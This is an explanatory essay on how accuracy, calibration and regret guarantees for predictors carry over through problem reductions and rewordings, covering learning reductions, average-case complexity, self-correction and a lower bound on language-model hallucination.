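# When guarantees about a predictor carry over to reduced or reworded problems

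## What does it mean for a guarantee to carry over?

A performance guarantee is a statement, proved or measured, about how well a predictor does on a particular collection of questions. For example, a spam filter might misjudge at most 2% of a company's incoming mail, or it might rain on about 70% of the days for which a forecaster gave a 70% chance of rain. The guarantee holds for those questions, but people nearly always want to rely on it for others too. The new questions may translate into the old ones, as a timetabling problem can be turned into a graph-colouring problem, or they may be the old ones reworded. Complexity theorists have long used translations between problems to compare their difficulty, and *On Reductions and Representations of Learning Problems in Euclidean Spaces* (Chornomaz, Moran and Waknine, 2024) traces the same idea in learning theory back to the 1980s. More recently,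 researchers have tested language models by giving a model the same problem in several wordings and comparing the results.

*A Knapsack by Any Other Name* (Duchnowski, Pavlick and Koller, 2025) gives an example small enough to follow by hand. The textbook wording is about a graph, which is a set of points (nodes) with lines (edges) between some of them. This graph has four nodes, with edges between 1 and 3, 1 and 4, and 2 and 4. The solver must colour the nodes with as few colours as possible so that no edge joins two nodes of the same colour. In the everyday wording, a teacher wants to put four students into as few groups as possible without putting friends together, and the pairs of friends match the edges. Two colours are enough, one for nodes 1 and 2 and the other for 3 and 4, and the same split gives the teacher two groups. A yes/no version is simpler to score, such as whether two groups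 are enough for a given list of friendships among four students.

### The basic terms

A predictor is any program or model that maps a question to an answer or to a probability. A task consists of a set of questions with correct answers, a distribution over the questions (how often each one comes up), and a loss (a rule for scoring answers, where lower is better). Complexity theorists who study typical cases also include the distribution in their definition of a problem. The survey *Average-Case Complexity* defines a distributional decision problem as a yes/no problem together with a distribution of inputs. A predictor that gets 99% of one school's friendship lists right may do much worse at a school with more tangled friendships, and under this definition predicting the lists at each school is a different task.

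A probability can be attached to a question even when its answer follows from the friendship list, because working the answer out takes effort and a predictor with limited time is uncertain. Kosoy (2016), in *Optimal Polynomial-Time Estimators*, illustrates this with a car's number plate, 7614829. A little mental arithmetic suggests a probability of about 22% that the number is prime, although nothing about it is random (it equals 271 × 28099).

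The usual loss for probabilities is the Brier score, the mean squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where a yes counts as 1 and a no as 0. A perfect predictor scores 0. *PredictaBoard* (2025), a benchmark of how well one can predict a language model's successes, gives as a baseline the score of a predictor that always outputs the overall share q of yes answers. That score is q(1 − q), or 0.25 when half the answers are yes.

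A predictor is calibrated if, among the questions to which it assigns probability p, a fraction p turn out true. *Calibration without labels in multiple testing* (2026) writes this condition as E(Y | g) = g, where g is the predictor's output and Y is the outcome. Calibration is a weaker requirement than accuracy. If a fraction q of all questions turn out true, a predictor that always outputs q is perfectly calibrated but retains no information that distinguishes one question from another. Charpentier and Fernandes Machado (2026), in *Decomposing Probabilistic Scores*, therefore treat calibration as relative to the information that a predictor retains.

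Regret is a predictor's loss minus the lowest loss achievable on the same task. *Learning Reductions that Really Work* (Beygelzimer, Daumé and colleagues, 2015) takes that minimum over all possible predictors. The subtraction matters for noisy questions such as tomorrow's weather, where even the best forecaster has a positive Brier score. In the grouping example, the friendship list determines the answer, so the lowest achievable loss is zero and regret equals loss.

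Finally, a reduction is a procedure that turns each question of a task A into one or more questions of a task B, and turns the answers to B into an answer to A. Let A be the teacher's task and B the graph task. Each student becomes a node and each friendship an edge, and a yes about colours is then translated into a yes about groups. *Problem Reductions at Scale* (Pan, An and Liu, 2026) calls the translation of questions the forward map and the translation of answers the inverse map. The paper's software library holds 265 reductions among 190 types of hard problem, so a good solver for one type can be used for every type that reduces to that one through a chain of reductions.

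### The translated predictor and the model asked directly

Suppose a model does well on the graph questions. The claim that it will also do well on the teacher's questions could mean two things. It could be about the translated predictor (mathematicians call it the pullback), a system that rewrites the teacher's list as a graph, gives the graph to the model and converts the answer back. Or it could be about the same model when the teacher types in the question about students without translating it.

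Theorems about reductions concern the translated predictor. The blog post *Alternative Machine Learning Reductions Definitions* gives their general form. A map R turns examples of A into examples of B, and a map Q turns a predictor b for B into a predictor for A. The theorem bounds the loss of the translated predictor, Q(b, x), by some function of b's loss on the translated examples. The bound does not involve b's loss on the untranslated question x, which is often undefined because, for example, a graph-colouring solver cannot take a paragraph about students as input.

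A language model can read both, so the two claims are easy to confuse. Most experiments on language models measure the direct claim. For example, *Did the Problem Actually Get Harder?* (Sayeedi, Sayeedi and colleagues, 2026) gave twelve models reworded problems directly, from graph colouring and eleven other families. Accuracy fell, although the team had chosen the rewordings for how well they defeated a separate panel of models.

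A drop of this kind does not contradict any theorem about reductions. Suppose a model answers every graph question correctly but outputs "no" for any text that mentions students. The translated predictor never errs on the teacher's task, because the model inside it receives only graphs. Given the teacher's question directly, the model is wrong whenever two groups are enough. So even with a perfect reduction, a perfect score on B does not limit how badly the model may do on A in A's original wording.

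Some intermediate systems use a language model to translate the problem and a conventional solver to do the rest. Because the model is a fallible predictor, the theorems help only to the extent that it translates correctly.

### The exact-transfer identity

Let r(x) be the translation of a question x, and let b be the predictor on B. The translated predictor's output on x is then b(r(x)). In the simple case where two conditions hold, every guarantee about b carries over in full to the translated predictor.

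1. The reduction preserves correct answers: for every question x that can come up in A, the correct answer to x is the correct answer to r(x).
2. The reduction sends A's question distribution exactly to B's: anyone who draws x at random from A and translates it gets r(x) with just the frequencies that B prescribes. Chornomaz and colleagues use the standard name for the distribution of r(x), the push-forward.

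Under these conditions, the pair (prediction, outcome) has the same distribution on both tasks. For a question x of A, the prediction is b(r(x)) and the outcome is the correct answer to x. By the first condition, x and r(x) have the same correct answer, so this is the same pair that b produces on the question r(x) of B. By the second condition, r(x) has B's distribution when x has A's, so the pairs also have the same distribution.

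The rest follows because the familiar measures depend only on this pair. The error rate is the probability that the prediction and the outcome disagree, the Brier score is the mean of their squared difference, and calibration is a condition on how often the outcome is a yes for each value of the prediction. *Calibration in Context* (2026) defines scoring rules as functions of a prediction and an observation, so guarantees stated with any other scoring rule carry over as well. The proof does not depend on how b works, so b may be a solver, a language model or a person.

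The guarantee still carries over after small changes to the set-up. If the teacher asks instead whether two groups are too few, every yes becomes a no, the translated predictor outputs 1 − p instead of p, and the squared difference stays the same. If outcomes are noisy, the translated question and its outcome must have the joint distribution that B prescribes. *Simplified and Unified Analysis of Various Learning Problems* (2019) includes a closely related equality in its definition of a reduction, requiring the loss on each original example to equal the loss on its translation.

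Here is the identity applied to four friendship lists. Each list comes up a quarter of the time, and so does its graph in B. The probabilities are invented.

| Friendships (edges) | Two groups enough? | Probability of yes, via the graph | Squared error | Probability of yes, asked directly | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–3, 1–4, 2–4 | yes | 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.7 | 0.09 |
| 1–2, 1–3, 2–3 | no | 0.2 | 0.04 | 0.4 | 0.16 |
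| 1–2, 2–3, 3–4, 1–4 | yes | 0.6 | 0.16 | 0.3 | 0.49 |
| 1–2, 1–3, 2–3, 3–4 | no | 0.6 | 0.36 | 0.6 | 0.36 |
| Mean | | | 0.1425 | | 0.275 |

The third column lists the model's outputs on the graph questions, which are also the translated predictor's outputs on the teacher's questions. The results are the same on both tasks. If a probability above 0.5 counts as a yes, one answer in four is wrong. The Brier score is 0.1425. Calibration is imperfect, since only one of the two questions given a probability of 0.6 is a yes.

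We can split the score further, as *Calibration in Context* does, into miscalibration minus discrimination plus uncertainty, and each part carries over separately. Uncertainty, here 0.25, is the score of a predictor that always outputs the overall share of yes answers. Replacing each stated probability with the observed frequency (0.9 with 1, 0.2 with 0, 0.6 with 0.5) would lower the score by 0.0175, to 0.125. That drop is the miscalibration, and discrimination is the remaining gap between 0.25 and 0.125, which is 0.125.

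None of this applies to the two columns on the right. Both conditions of the identity hold throughout, but the imaginary model gets half the questions wrong when asked directly. Its Brier score of 0.275 is worse than the 0.25 it would get by always outputting 0.5.

### What can break the identity

- The distribution can change: if the last list in the table makes up 70% of the teacher's questions and the others 10% each, while B keeps equal shares, the translated predictor's Brier score rises to 0.273, and Levin and Venkatesan, in *An Average Case NP-complete Graph Coloring Problem*, warn that standard reductions between hard problems typically land on a negligible fraction of the target's instances.
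- The reduction may preserve the answer only approximately: a translation that alters the correct answer to a fraction d of the questions can shift the error rate or the Brier score by as much as d, and human checkers judged 4.2% of a sample of Sayeedi and colleagues' machine-written rewordings unfaithful to the original.
- One question may need several queries: to find the smallest number of groups for four students, a system might ask whether one, two or three groups are enough, and a single wrong reply can spoil the result.
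- The translation can lose information: if questions with different chances of a yes turn into the same question of B, the scores still carry over but regret need not, and the best predictor for B may yield a translated predictor that is not the best for A, which is why Kosoy demands more of a reduction than correct answers.
- The model may not perform the translation, or may perform it badly: when GPT-4o had to turn graph-colouring problems into code for a solver, the share it solved optimally fell from 56% in textbook wording to about 12% in everyday wordings, in Duchnowski and colleagues' tests.

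### When nobody can grade the target task

The identity is mainly useful when the teacher's questions have no answer key, since with a key one could grade the model on them directly, without using graphs. AI evaluation seems to be moving toward questions without a key. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report that the capabilities relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, see a "growing chasm" between how AI performs on tasks where success is easy to verify and how it performs on open-ended ones.

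Without some correct answers, calibration error cannot be estimated reliably in the worst case. Wang (2026) proves this in *The Verification Tax* with a short argument that applies to the grouping example. Suppose a predictor outputs 0.6 on every question in a large ungraded batch. If 60% of the true answers are yes, it is perfectly calibrated; if all of them are yes, its calibration error is 0.4. The questions and outputs are the same in both cases, so any method that uses only those must return the same estimate, which will be off by at least 0.2 in one of the cases. More queries do not help, and neither does using a more capable model as judge. Because this is a worst-case result, outside knowledge about the predictor can still make a reliable estimate possible.

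A reduction supplies the right sort of outside knowledge because it lets us use the known answers to B's questions. Neither condition of the identity requires anyone to grade a question of A. We can test the second condition by comparing the translated questions with B's own. The first is harder to establish because spot checks cannot confirm it when nobody knows the answers, so it has to follow from the definitions of the two tasks. For students and graphs, the proof takes one line. For a task such as writing a good research paper, no definition is precise enough to start from, so success on gradable tasks supports only a guess about that task.

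For the model asked directly, we need one more measurement, which also requires no answer key. We put each question to the model both ways and record the gap between the two probabilities. For probabilities p and p′ and an outcome y of 0 or 1, the squared errors differ by |p − p′| × |p + p′ − 2y|. The second factor is at most 2, so the two Brier scores differ by at most twice the average gap. In the table the average gap is 0.175, which allows a difference of up to 0.35, while the actual difference is 0.1325. That bound is too loose to reassure the teacher much, but it tightens as the gap shrinks. If the model gives the same probability both ways on every question, its score equals the translated predictor's.

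## How much error does a reduction between learning tasks add?

The exact-transfer identity applies to a finished predictor and a reduction that turns each question into exactly one other question. In a learning task, the predictor has to be trained on labelled examples, so the reduction must translate the examples as well as the questions. Most useful reductions in machine learning also turn one question into many, so mistakes can add up.

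### Prediction-preserving reductions

Pitt and Warmuth (*Prediction-preserving reducibility*, 1990) studied a kind of reduction that adds no error. Their learner sees strings of symbols that a hidden rule has labelled + or −, and must then label a new string from the same distribution, without having to describe the rule. The rule belongs to a known class, such as the Boolean formulas (built from variables with "and", "or" and "not") or the finite automata (machines that read a string once, from left to right, using a fixed number of internal states). A class is predictable if some algorithm can reach any chosen error rate under every distribution of strings. The algorithm's running time and the number of examples it uses may grow only polynomially with the length of the strings, the size of the rule and the inverse of the error rate.

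Warmuth's *Towards Representation Independence in PAC Learning* defines a reduction from class A to class B using two maps. The map f translates strings and must run in polynomial time. The map g translates rules, so that a rule r of A labels a string w as + exactly when g(r) labels f(w) as +. The map g must exist and must not make rules more than polynomially longer, but no one has to compute it.

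If A reduces to B and B is predictable, then A is predictable too. The learner for A translates each example, keeps its label, and passes it to the learner for B. To predict the label of a new string, it translates the string and returns the prediction of the learner for B. The reduction ensures that some rule of B fits all the translated examples. The guarantee for B covers every distribution, including that of the translated strings. The error rate is the same on both tasks.

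The translation can be simple. Take the formula (x₁ and x₃) or (x₂ and x₄). An automaton that reads the four bits once has to remember x₁ and x₂ until it reads x₃ and x₄, and for longer formulas of this pattern the number of states grows exponentially. But if f writes the string twice, so that 0101 becomes 01010101, the automaton can check x₁ and x₃ on the first copy and x₂ and x₄ on the second. For a formula with s such terms and strings of length n, s copies and roughly s × n states are enough. Pitt and Warmuth showed that all Boolean formulas reduce to automata, so an algorithm that predicts automata would also predict Boolean formulas.

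Kearns and Valiant proved in *Cryptographic Limitations on Learning Boolean Formulae and Finite Automata* that an efficient learner for Boolean formulas could break the RSA cryptosystem, even if its predictions were only slightly better than random guesses. If RSA is secure, then formulas cannot be predicted efficiently, and by the reduction, neither can automata.

The reduction preserves a formula's predictions but not its form. Warmuth explains that, given examples that fit some formula of the form (x and y) or (r and s), finding a formula of that form is NP-hard. Predicting its labels is easy, though, because the formula is equivalent to (x or r) and (x or s) and (y or r) and (y or s). If we treat each bracket as a new variable, this is a plain "and" of variables, one of the first classes that researchers learned to predict.

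### One question turned into many

Pitt and Warmuth assumed that some rule fits every example perfectly. Beygelzimer, Dani and colleagues (2005), in *Error Limiting Reductions Between Classification Tasks*, dropped that assumption and made none about how the examples arise. They call a reduction error-limiting if the translated predictor's loss is at most g(ε), where ε is the largest loss of any base predictor on the questions the reduction creates, and g is a continuous, nondecreasing function with g(0) = 0. The guarantee is relative, since it leaves open whether anyone can learn to answer those questions.

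The standard example is one-against-all, which reduces a choice among k classes to k yes/no questions. To recognise a handwritten digit, the system uses ten binary predictors, one for each digit, that output whether the image shows that digit. It picks the digit that received a yes, choosing at random among them if there are several and among all ten if there are none. If the average error rate over the k questions is ε, the error rate of the whole system is at most (k − 1)ε, according to a 2015 survey by Beygelzimer and colleagues.

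We can see where the factor comes from by counting mistakes on a single image of a 7.

- If the only mistake is a missed yes, all ten outputs are no and the system guesses, with a 90% chance of being wrong. A binary error rate of 0.1 on this image has become 0.9, which is nine times as much.
- If the only mistake is a false yes, two digits tie and the system is wrong half the time. The error has grown from 0.1 to 0.5, or five times.
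- If both happen, the system is certainly wrong, but it took two mistakes, so 0.2 has become 1. That is again five times.

Further mistakes only lower the ratio, so the worst case is k − 1. Missed yeses add the most error, so weighting the training examples to make the binary predictors lean towards yes reduces the factor to roughly k/2. The survey reports that this weighting also helps in practice.

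No error rate exceeds 1, so a bound of 1 or more is empty. The table shows how soon that happens.

| Classes k | (k − 1)ε when ε = 0.01 | (k/2)ε when ε = 0.01 | (k − 1)ε is empty from | (k/2)ε is empty from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.02 | 0.015 | ε = 0.5 | ε = 0.667 |
| 10 | 0.09 | 0.05 | ε = 0.111 | ε = 0.2 |
| 100 | 0.99 | 0.5 | ε = 0.0101 | ε = 0.02 |
| 1,000 | empty | empty | ε = 0.001 | ε = 0.002 |

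The error bound in the row for 100 classes can be reached. A binary predictor that always answers no is wrong on one question in 100, so ε is 0.01. The system then guesses the class at random and is wrong 99% of the time, which equals the bound. A developer could truthfully advertise 99% accuracy on the binary questions even though the system is useless.

Other reductions avoid the dependence on k. With error-correcting output codes, each class gets a codeword of zeros and ones, and each binary question is about one digit of the correct class's codeword. The system picks the class whose codeword is closest to the answers. If every two codewords differ in half their digits, at least a quarter of the answers must be wrong before the system picks the wrong class. It therefore picks the wrong class on at most a fraction 4ε of the examples, however many classes there are. The blog post *The State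 of the Reduction* lists this bound among the known results.

### Noise, and why regret works better

Suppose that tomorrow will be sunny with probability 0.46, cloudy with probability 0.27 and rainy with probability 0.27, and that nobody can know more than this. Even the best yes/no predictors for the three kinds of weather then have an average error rate ε of one third, so the bound (k − 1)ε is two thirds. Regret leaves out this unavoidable error because it counts only the loss above the lowest achievable. Beygelzimer and colleagues call a reduction consistent if zero regret on the created questions guarantees zero regret on the original one.

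One-against-all is inconsistent, and the weather example shows why. In general, the three classes have probabilities 1/2 − 2d, 1/4 + d and 1/4 + d, with d between 0 and 1/12 (d is 0.02 in the weather example). Every class has a probability below one half, so the best answer to each yes/no question is no. The system then guesses among the three classes and is wrong with probability 2/3. The best possible predictor always picks the first class and is wrong with probability 1/2 + 2d. One-against-all therefore has a regret of 1/6 − 2d, or about 0.127 for the weather, and more data would not reduce it because every binary predictor is already optimal.

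To fix this, the base predictor outputs a probability f(a) for each class a and is scored by squared error (the loss behind the Brier score). The system then picks the class with the highest output. The bound on regret takes only a few steps to derive.

1. Fix one question and let p(a) be the true probability of class a. The squared-error regret on class a is (f(a) − p(a))², because the unavoidable noise cancels.
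2. Suppose the system picks class a when a* is the most likely class. Its regret is the gap p(a*) − p(a).
3. To be picked, a must have an output at least as high as a*. The cheapest way for the base predictor to make this mistake is to output the midpoint of p(a) and p(a*) for both classes. Each output is then off by half the gap, and the two squared errors add up to gap²/2.
4. The base predictor can be exactly right on the other classes, so its average regret r over the k questions is at least gap²/(2k).
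5. Solving for the gap gives a regret of at most √(2kr). The bound survives averaging over many questions because the square root is a concave function.

In the weather example the gap is 0.19, so the system is guaranteed to pick sun when r is below about 0.006. The bound is tight because a base predictor that outputs the midpoints reaches it. In the survey's experiments on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, the regression version also beat the yes/no version.

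Training minimises squared error here as a surrogate for the error rate, which is computationally intractable to minimise directly. A surrogate regret bound, such as √(2kr), limits the regret in the loss that matters by a function of the regret in the surrogate. Tan and Zhang (2021), in *On Loss Functions and Regret Bounds for Multi-category Classification*, prove such bounds for proper scoring rules in general, which are losses whose expected value is lowest when the stated probabilities are the true ones. Some reasonable-looking surrogates have no such guarantee. Weston and Watkins's and Crammer and Singer's multi-class versions of the hinge loss, which support vector machines use, can fail to lead to the best classifier even with unlimited data. Each surrogate bound also concerns only one pair of losses, and predictors that are good for many losses at once need conditions closer to calibration.

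### Error-correcting tournaments

Because of the square root, the bound √(2kr) is large even when r is small. With ten classes, a regret of 0.01 on the created questions allows a regret of 0.45 on the original one, and with a hundred classes the bound exceeds 1 and guarantees nothing. A probabilistic version of error-correcting codes has a bound of 4√r, which doesn't depend on k but is still 0.4 at r = 0.01. Beygelzimer, Langford and Ravikumar (2009), in *Error-Correcting Tournaments*, found a reduction whose regret is at most 5.5r, or 0.055 at the same r.

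The reduction starts from a tree of yes/no questions that repeatedly splits the set of classes. The obvious version is inconsistent, because giving the best answer to each question can still lead to a suboptimal class. For example, tomorrow's weather might be sunny with probability 0.46, cloudy with probability 0.27 and rainy with probability 0.27. If the first question is whether it will be cloudy or rainy, the best answer is yes, which is right with probability 0.54. The system then has to choose between cloud and rain, and either choice is wrong with probability 0.73. Predicting sun would have been wrong with probability 0.54.

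The filter tree runs in the opposite direction, like a knockout tournament. It first compares cloud with rain, then compares the winner, say cloud, with sun. The predictor for this second comparison trains only on days that turned out sunny or cloudy, because rainy days contain no information about which of the two is more likely. Sun is more likely than cloud, 0.46 to 0.27, so the system correctly picks sun. The regret is at most the average binary regret times the tree's depth, which is about 10 for a thousand classes.

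A single wrong comparison can still knock out the best class. The full construction therefore runs m knockout tournaments side by side, with each class appearing at most once per round, and then holds a final among the m winners. The final gives each comparison a weight based on how many first-phase winners each side has already overcome. To eliminate the winner of a branch containing four first-phase winners, a rival must win the equivalent of four comparisons. For k classes, with k up to 2⁶², the regret is at most (4 + 2(ln k)/m + 2√((ln k)/m)) times r, provided m is not too large. Setting m = 4 ln k gives a factor of 4 + 0.5 + 1 = 5.5. No deterministic reduction from more than two classes to binary questions can guarantee a factor below 2.

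The later comparisons depend on the winners of the earlier ones, so r is an average over comparisons that the predictor's own answers help determine. A good score on a fixed list of pairwise comparisons therefore does not establish that r is small.

### Subproblems that no available learner can solve

All these bounds start from a good base predictor, but a reduction may create questions for which no available learner can produce one. Beygelzimer and colleagues raise this objection themselves. In their example, there are three classes and a single feature, which equals 1, 2 or 3 according to the class. A linear predictor can only set a threshold on that number. A threshold can separate class 1 or class 3 from the rest, but not class 2, which lies in the middle. If the classes are equally common, the best threshold for class 2 is wrong on a third of the examples. When that predictor always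 outputs no and the other two are perfect, one-against-all errs on two ninths of all examples. A reduction that trains one predictor for each pair of classes avoids this problem, because a threshold can separate any two of them.

This example is consistent with the theorems because they measure regret against the best of all predictors, including those the learner cannot represent, so the linear predictor's shortfall counts as regret. *Alternative Machine Learning Reductions Definitions* suggests measuring against the best predictor in a limited set instead. It gives such a bound for one reduction, from importance-weighted to ordinary binary classification, and notes that little more was known. The cryptographic results show how bad the mismatch can be. Copying the input is a correct reduction from a restricted kind of formula to automata, but if RSA is secure, no efficient algorithm can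 predict automata in general.

The survey's reply is mostly empirical. Boosting, which combines many weak predictors into a strong one, could in theory create subproblems that are too hard, yet it works very well. The survey's main test uses two language tasks: labelling each word with its part of speech, and finding names in text. The team reduced both to a sequence of choices, reduced the choices to regression, and compared the result with specialised systems. For parts of speech, the reduction was one of three approaches that reached very good accuracy within a few minutes of training. One established toolkit needed over five hours to match even a simple baseline that labelled each word separately. For names, the reduction clearly did better than nearly every other system. This is good evidence that reductions can work on natural problems, although the team was testing its own software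 and tried only two tasks.

The same survey acknowledges that the exact factors in the bounds are poor guides to which reduction will do better. Tournaments have much stronger guarantees than one-against-all, yet one-against-all often wins in practice because its questions suit the learner better. The weighted all-pairs reduction of Beygelzimer and colleagues has a proven guarantee that its loss is at most twice the weighted binary loss. In their 2005 experiments on a data set of glass types, the version that the proof covers had an average cost of 245 with boosted naive Bayes as the base learner, against 763 for an established method. With decision trees, its cost was 722, against 197 for a different established method. The theorem was true in both cases, but the base learners differed in how well they handled the created questions, which has to be measured.

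### From judging answers to generating them

A reduction can also show that a task is hard, as with RSA. If a good solution to B would yield a good solution to A, and A has no good solution, then neither does B. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) applies this reasoning to false statements by language models. Task A is to judge whether a statement is valid, and task B is to generate valid statements. The paper shows how to turn any generator into a judge, so the errors a judge must make imply errors in generation.

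The result concerns a base model, meaning a language model that has learned to imitate a large body of text but has had no further training as an assistant. In the version without prompts, the inequality is

err ≥ 2 · err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

and its terms have the following meanings.

- V is the set of valid plausible statements and E the set of plausible errors, and |V| and |E| are their sizes. The training distribution contains no errors.
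- err is the probability that the model generates a statement in E.
- err_iiv is the error rate on the "Is-It-Valid" task. Half the statements in this task come from the training distribution and half are errors picked uniformly from E. The judge labels a statement valid if the model's probability of generating it is above 1/|E|.
- δ measures miscalibration. It is the absolute difference between the model's own output and the training distribution in how often they produce statements above that threshold.

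The inequality follows from splitting 2 · err_iiv into the share of training text at or below the threshold and the share of E above it. The model gives each error above the threshold a probability of more than 1/|E|, so these errors make up at least as large a share of the model's output as of E. The share of training text at or below the threshold differs by δ from the corresponding share of the model's output. That part of the output consists of errors and valid statements, and the valid statements contribute at most 1/|E| each, or |V|/|E| in total. So 2 · err_iiv is at most err + |V|/|E| + δ, which rearranges to the inequality.

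With prompts, the term |V|/|E| becomes the largest number of valid answers to any prompt divided by the smallest number of errors. A birthday question has 364 wrong answers and two valid ones, the right date and "I don't know", so this term is 2/364, or about 0.005. As an invented example, suppose that 20% of the questions are about people whose birthdays are missing from the training data, that the model has learned the rest perfectly, and that the text it imitates always gives a date. The judge can do no better than a coin flip on the unknown 20%, so err_iiv is 0.1 and the model's error rate must be at least 0.195 − δ. A model that spreads its probability evenly over all dates for unknown people has δ = 0 and is wrong about 20% of the time, just above the bound. If it answers "I don't know" for those people instead, it makes no errors, but δ rises to 0.2 and the bound falls below zero,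 so it guarantees nothing.

In practice nobody has a list of what a model could not have learned, so Kalai and colleagues estimate it from the training data. If facts follow no pattern, the share of training examples whose fact appears exactly once indicates how many facts are missing from the data. With N training examples, the error rate is, with 99% probability, at least that share minus 2/364 (for birthdays), minus (35 + 6 ln N)/√N, minus δ. If that share is a fifth, a calibrated model should get about a fifth wrong. The correction for N is large for small training sets, though, at about 0.12 for a million examples compared with 0.015 for a hundred million.

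How useful the bound is in practice therefore depends on δ. Kalai and colleagues argue that δ should be small after pretraining, because it equals the rate at which the training loss changes as the probabilities above the threshold are rescaled. If δ were not close to zero, a simple rescaling would lower the loss, and training should already have found it. Published measurements of GPT-4 are consistent with this, showing good calibration on multiple-choice questions before reinforcement learning and worse calibration after it. The argument does not extend to finished assistants. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) write in the later journal version, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, that aligned models should not hallucinate and should therefore be poorly calibrated in this sense.

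The meaning of validity in the inequality also depends on how one draws the line between V and E. *Innovation* (2026) notes that in an earlier framework by Kalai and Vempala, a fact is any statement that the source of documents can produce, so a model trained on Wikipedia hallucinates whenever it generates a statement absent from Wikipedia. The judge in the theorem is a translated predictor, which compares the model's generation probability with a threshold. If a user asks the model in words whether a statement is true, its accuracy may be higher or lower than the translated predictor's, and the inequality does not constrain it.

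Limits on what a learner can represent, which weakened the guarantees for one-against-all, strengthen the lower bound here. Kalai and colleagues illustrate this with trigram models, an older type of language model that predicts each word from the previous two. The prompts are "She lost it and was completely out of" and "He lost it and was completely out of", and the possible answers are "her mind" and "his mind". Both prompts end in the same two words, so a trigram model must treat them identically, and no threshold on its probabilities can judge validity better than a coin flip. When each prompt has exactly one correct answer among C choices, the model's error rate is at least 2(1 − 1/C) times the lowest error rate of any such threshold, with no δ to subtract. Here C = 2 and the best threshold is wrong half the time, so every trigram model gets at least half of these completions wrong, however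 much text it has seen.

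## Does accuracy on typical instances carry over to every instance?

Pitt and Warmuth's learners had a guarantee for every distribution of strings, so the guarantee still held when a translation changed the distribution. A measured error rate holds only for the distribution it was measured on. A predictor that errs on 1% of B's questions may be wrong on every question that a reduction to B produces, because those questions may make up less than 1% of B.

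This can easily happen with the reduction from Boolean formulas to automata, which writes each string several times in a row. Of the 256 eight-bit strings, only 16 consist of a four-bit string written twice. Among 40-bit strings, only about one in a million is doubled in this way. A predictor that fails on exactly those strings is right on almost all random 40-bit strings, yet the translated predictor is always wrong. Duplicating an instance or changing its alphabet hardly matters in the theory of worst-case difficulty, but according to *Average-Case Complexity*, such operations can change the distribution of questions considerably.

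### The domination condition

A reduction must preserve the correct answer, and in the 1980s Leonid Levin added a second requirement to the definition. If a question is drawn at random from A and translated, the probability of getting any given question y of B must be at most c times the probability of y in B's own distribution. B's distribution is then said to dominate that of the translated questions.

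Let W be the set of B's questions that the predictor gets wrong, which has probability e in B. The translated predictor errs exactly when a translated question lands in W. Each question in W is at most c times as likely to appear after translation as it is in B, so the translated predictor's error rate is at most c × e.

With e = 1%, a factor of c = 20 allows an error rate of up to 20% on A. A factor of c = 200 gives a bound of 200%, which rules out nothing. The error rate on A can be as high as these bounds allow. Suppose B's questions are all equally likely and the translated questions spread evenly over 5% of them, so c = 20. If all the predictor's mistakes fall within that 5%, it gets a fifth of the translated questions wrong. If the translated questions fill only 0.5% of B, then c = 200 and the predictor can be wrong on all of them. To guarantee an error rate of at most 1% on A with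 c = 200, the predictor would need an error rate of at most 0.005% on B.

Complexity theorists let c grow polynomially with the length of the question. They can do this because they call a problem easy on average only if an algorithm can, in a moderate amount of time, reach any failure rate δ the user chooses. The proof in *Average-Case Complexity* therefore sets the failure rate of the algorithm for B to δ/c. A trained model's error rate is fixed, however, so the size of c matters a great deal.

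Levin also showed how to keep c small when some questions of A are far more common than others. Levin's target problem asks whether a given program accepts a given string within a given number of steps, where the program may make lucky guesses. The reduction compresses the original question, a string x, before putting it into the new one, because copying x directly fails the domination condition if x is much more common in A than a random string of its length would be. Common questions get short codes, which are also common in the target problem. For example, a string with probability 1/1,024 gets a code of at most 11 bits, and a sequence of random bits begins with any particular 11-bit code with probability 1/2,048.

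If A can produce even one question that never occurs in B, no finite c is large enough and the condition fails. Another bound covers this case. It uses the total variation distance between two distributions, which is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to the same set of questions. Since W is one such set, the error rate on A is at most e plus this distance. If 95% of the translated questions follow B's distribution and 5% are of a kind that B lacks, the distance is 0.05, so an error rate of 1% on B means an error rate of at most 6% on A.

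Which bound is better depends on how the two distributions differ. When the translated questions make up 5% of B, the distance is 0.95 and the second bound is 96%, while the domination condition gives a bound of 20%. The two bounds agree for the four friendship lists in the first section. The model was wrong on only one list, which made up 25% of B's questions and 70% of the teacher's questions in the altered version. Here c is 2.8 and the distance is 0.45, so the two bounds, 2.8 × 0.25 and 0.25 + 0.45, both equal 0.7, which is also the actual error rate.

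Under one distribution, a low average error even implies correctness on all but finitely many strings. This distribution gives each string a probability of about 2 to the power −K, where K is the length of the shortest program that outputs the string. *Average-Case Complexity* presents a short proof by Li and Vitányi. Suppose that a fast algorithm for a yes/no problem errs with probability at most 1/n³ on strings of length n, and consider the first string of that length that it gets wrong. A short program can find this string, given only n, by going through the strings in order until the algorithm makes a mistake. The string therefore has a small K and a probability not far below 1/n, which for large n is more than the 1/n³ allowed. So the algorithm can be wrong on only finitely many strings. Nobody knows an efficient way to draw questions from this distribution, so it does not offer a practical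 way to build a benchmark.

### Correcting a program that is right on most inputs

For some functions, accuracy on most inputs under the uniform distribution carries over to every input. A function f is randomly self-reducible if, for any x, we can compute f(x) from the values of f at a few random points, each uniformly random whatever x is. The points may depend on one another. Goldwasser and Micali introduced the idea in 1984 to show that certain encryption schemes are hard to break on average if the underlying problem is hard in the worst case.

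The reduction must be random, because a deterministic one always turns x into the same few questions, and a predictor with a tiny average error may be wrong on exactly those.

Rubinfeld, Luby and Blum (1994), in *Self-testing/correcting with applications to numerical problems*, used random self-reducibility to build self-correctors. A self-corrector turns a program that is right on most inputs into one that is right on every input with high probability, without looking at the program's code. The simplest case is a linear function modulo a prime, such as f(x) = 7x modulo 101. To find f(20), the self-corrector does the following.

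1. It picks a number r uniformly at random from 0 to 100, say 58.
2. It runs the program on x + r = 78 and on r = 58. The correct values are 41 and 2.
3. It subtracts the second value from the first. The result is 39, which is indeed 140 modulo 101.

The method works because f(x) = f(x + r) − f(r) for a linear function. The number r is uniformly random, and so is x + r, since adding a fixed x only shifts the values around a circle of 101 numbers. If the program is wrong on 10% of inputs, each of the two calls fails with probability 10%, so at least one fails with probability at most 20%. This bound holds even though the two calls depend on each other, and it holds for every x, including any on which the program is always wrong.

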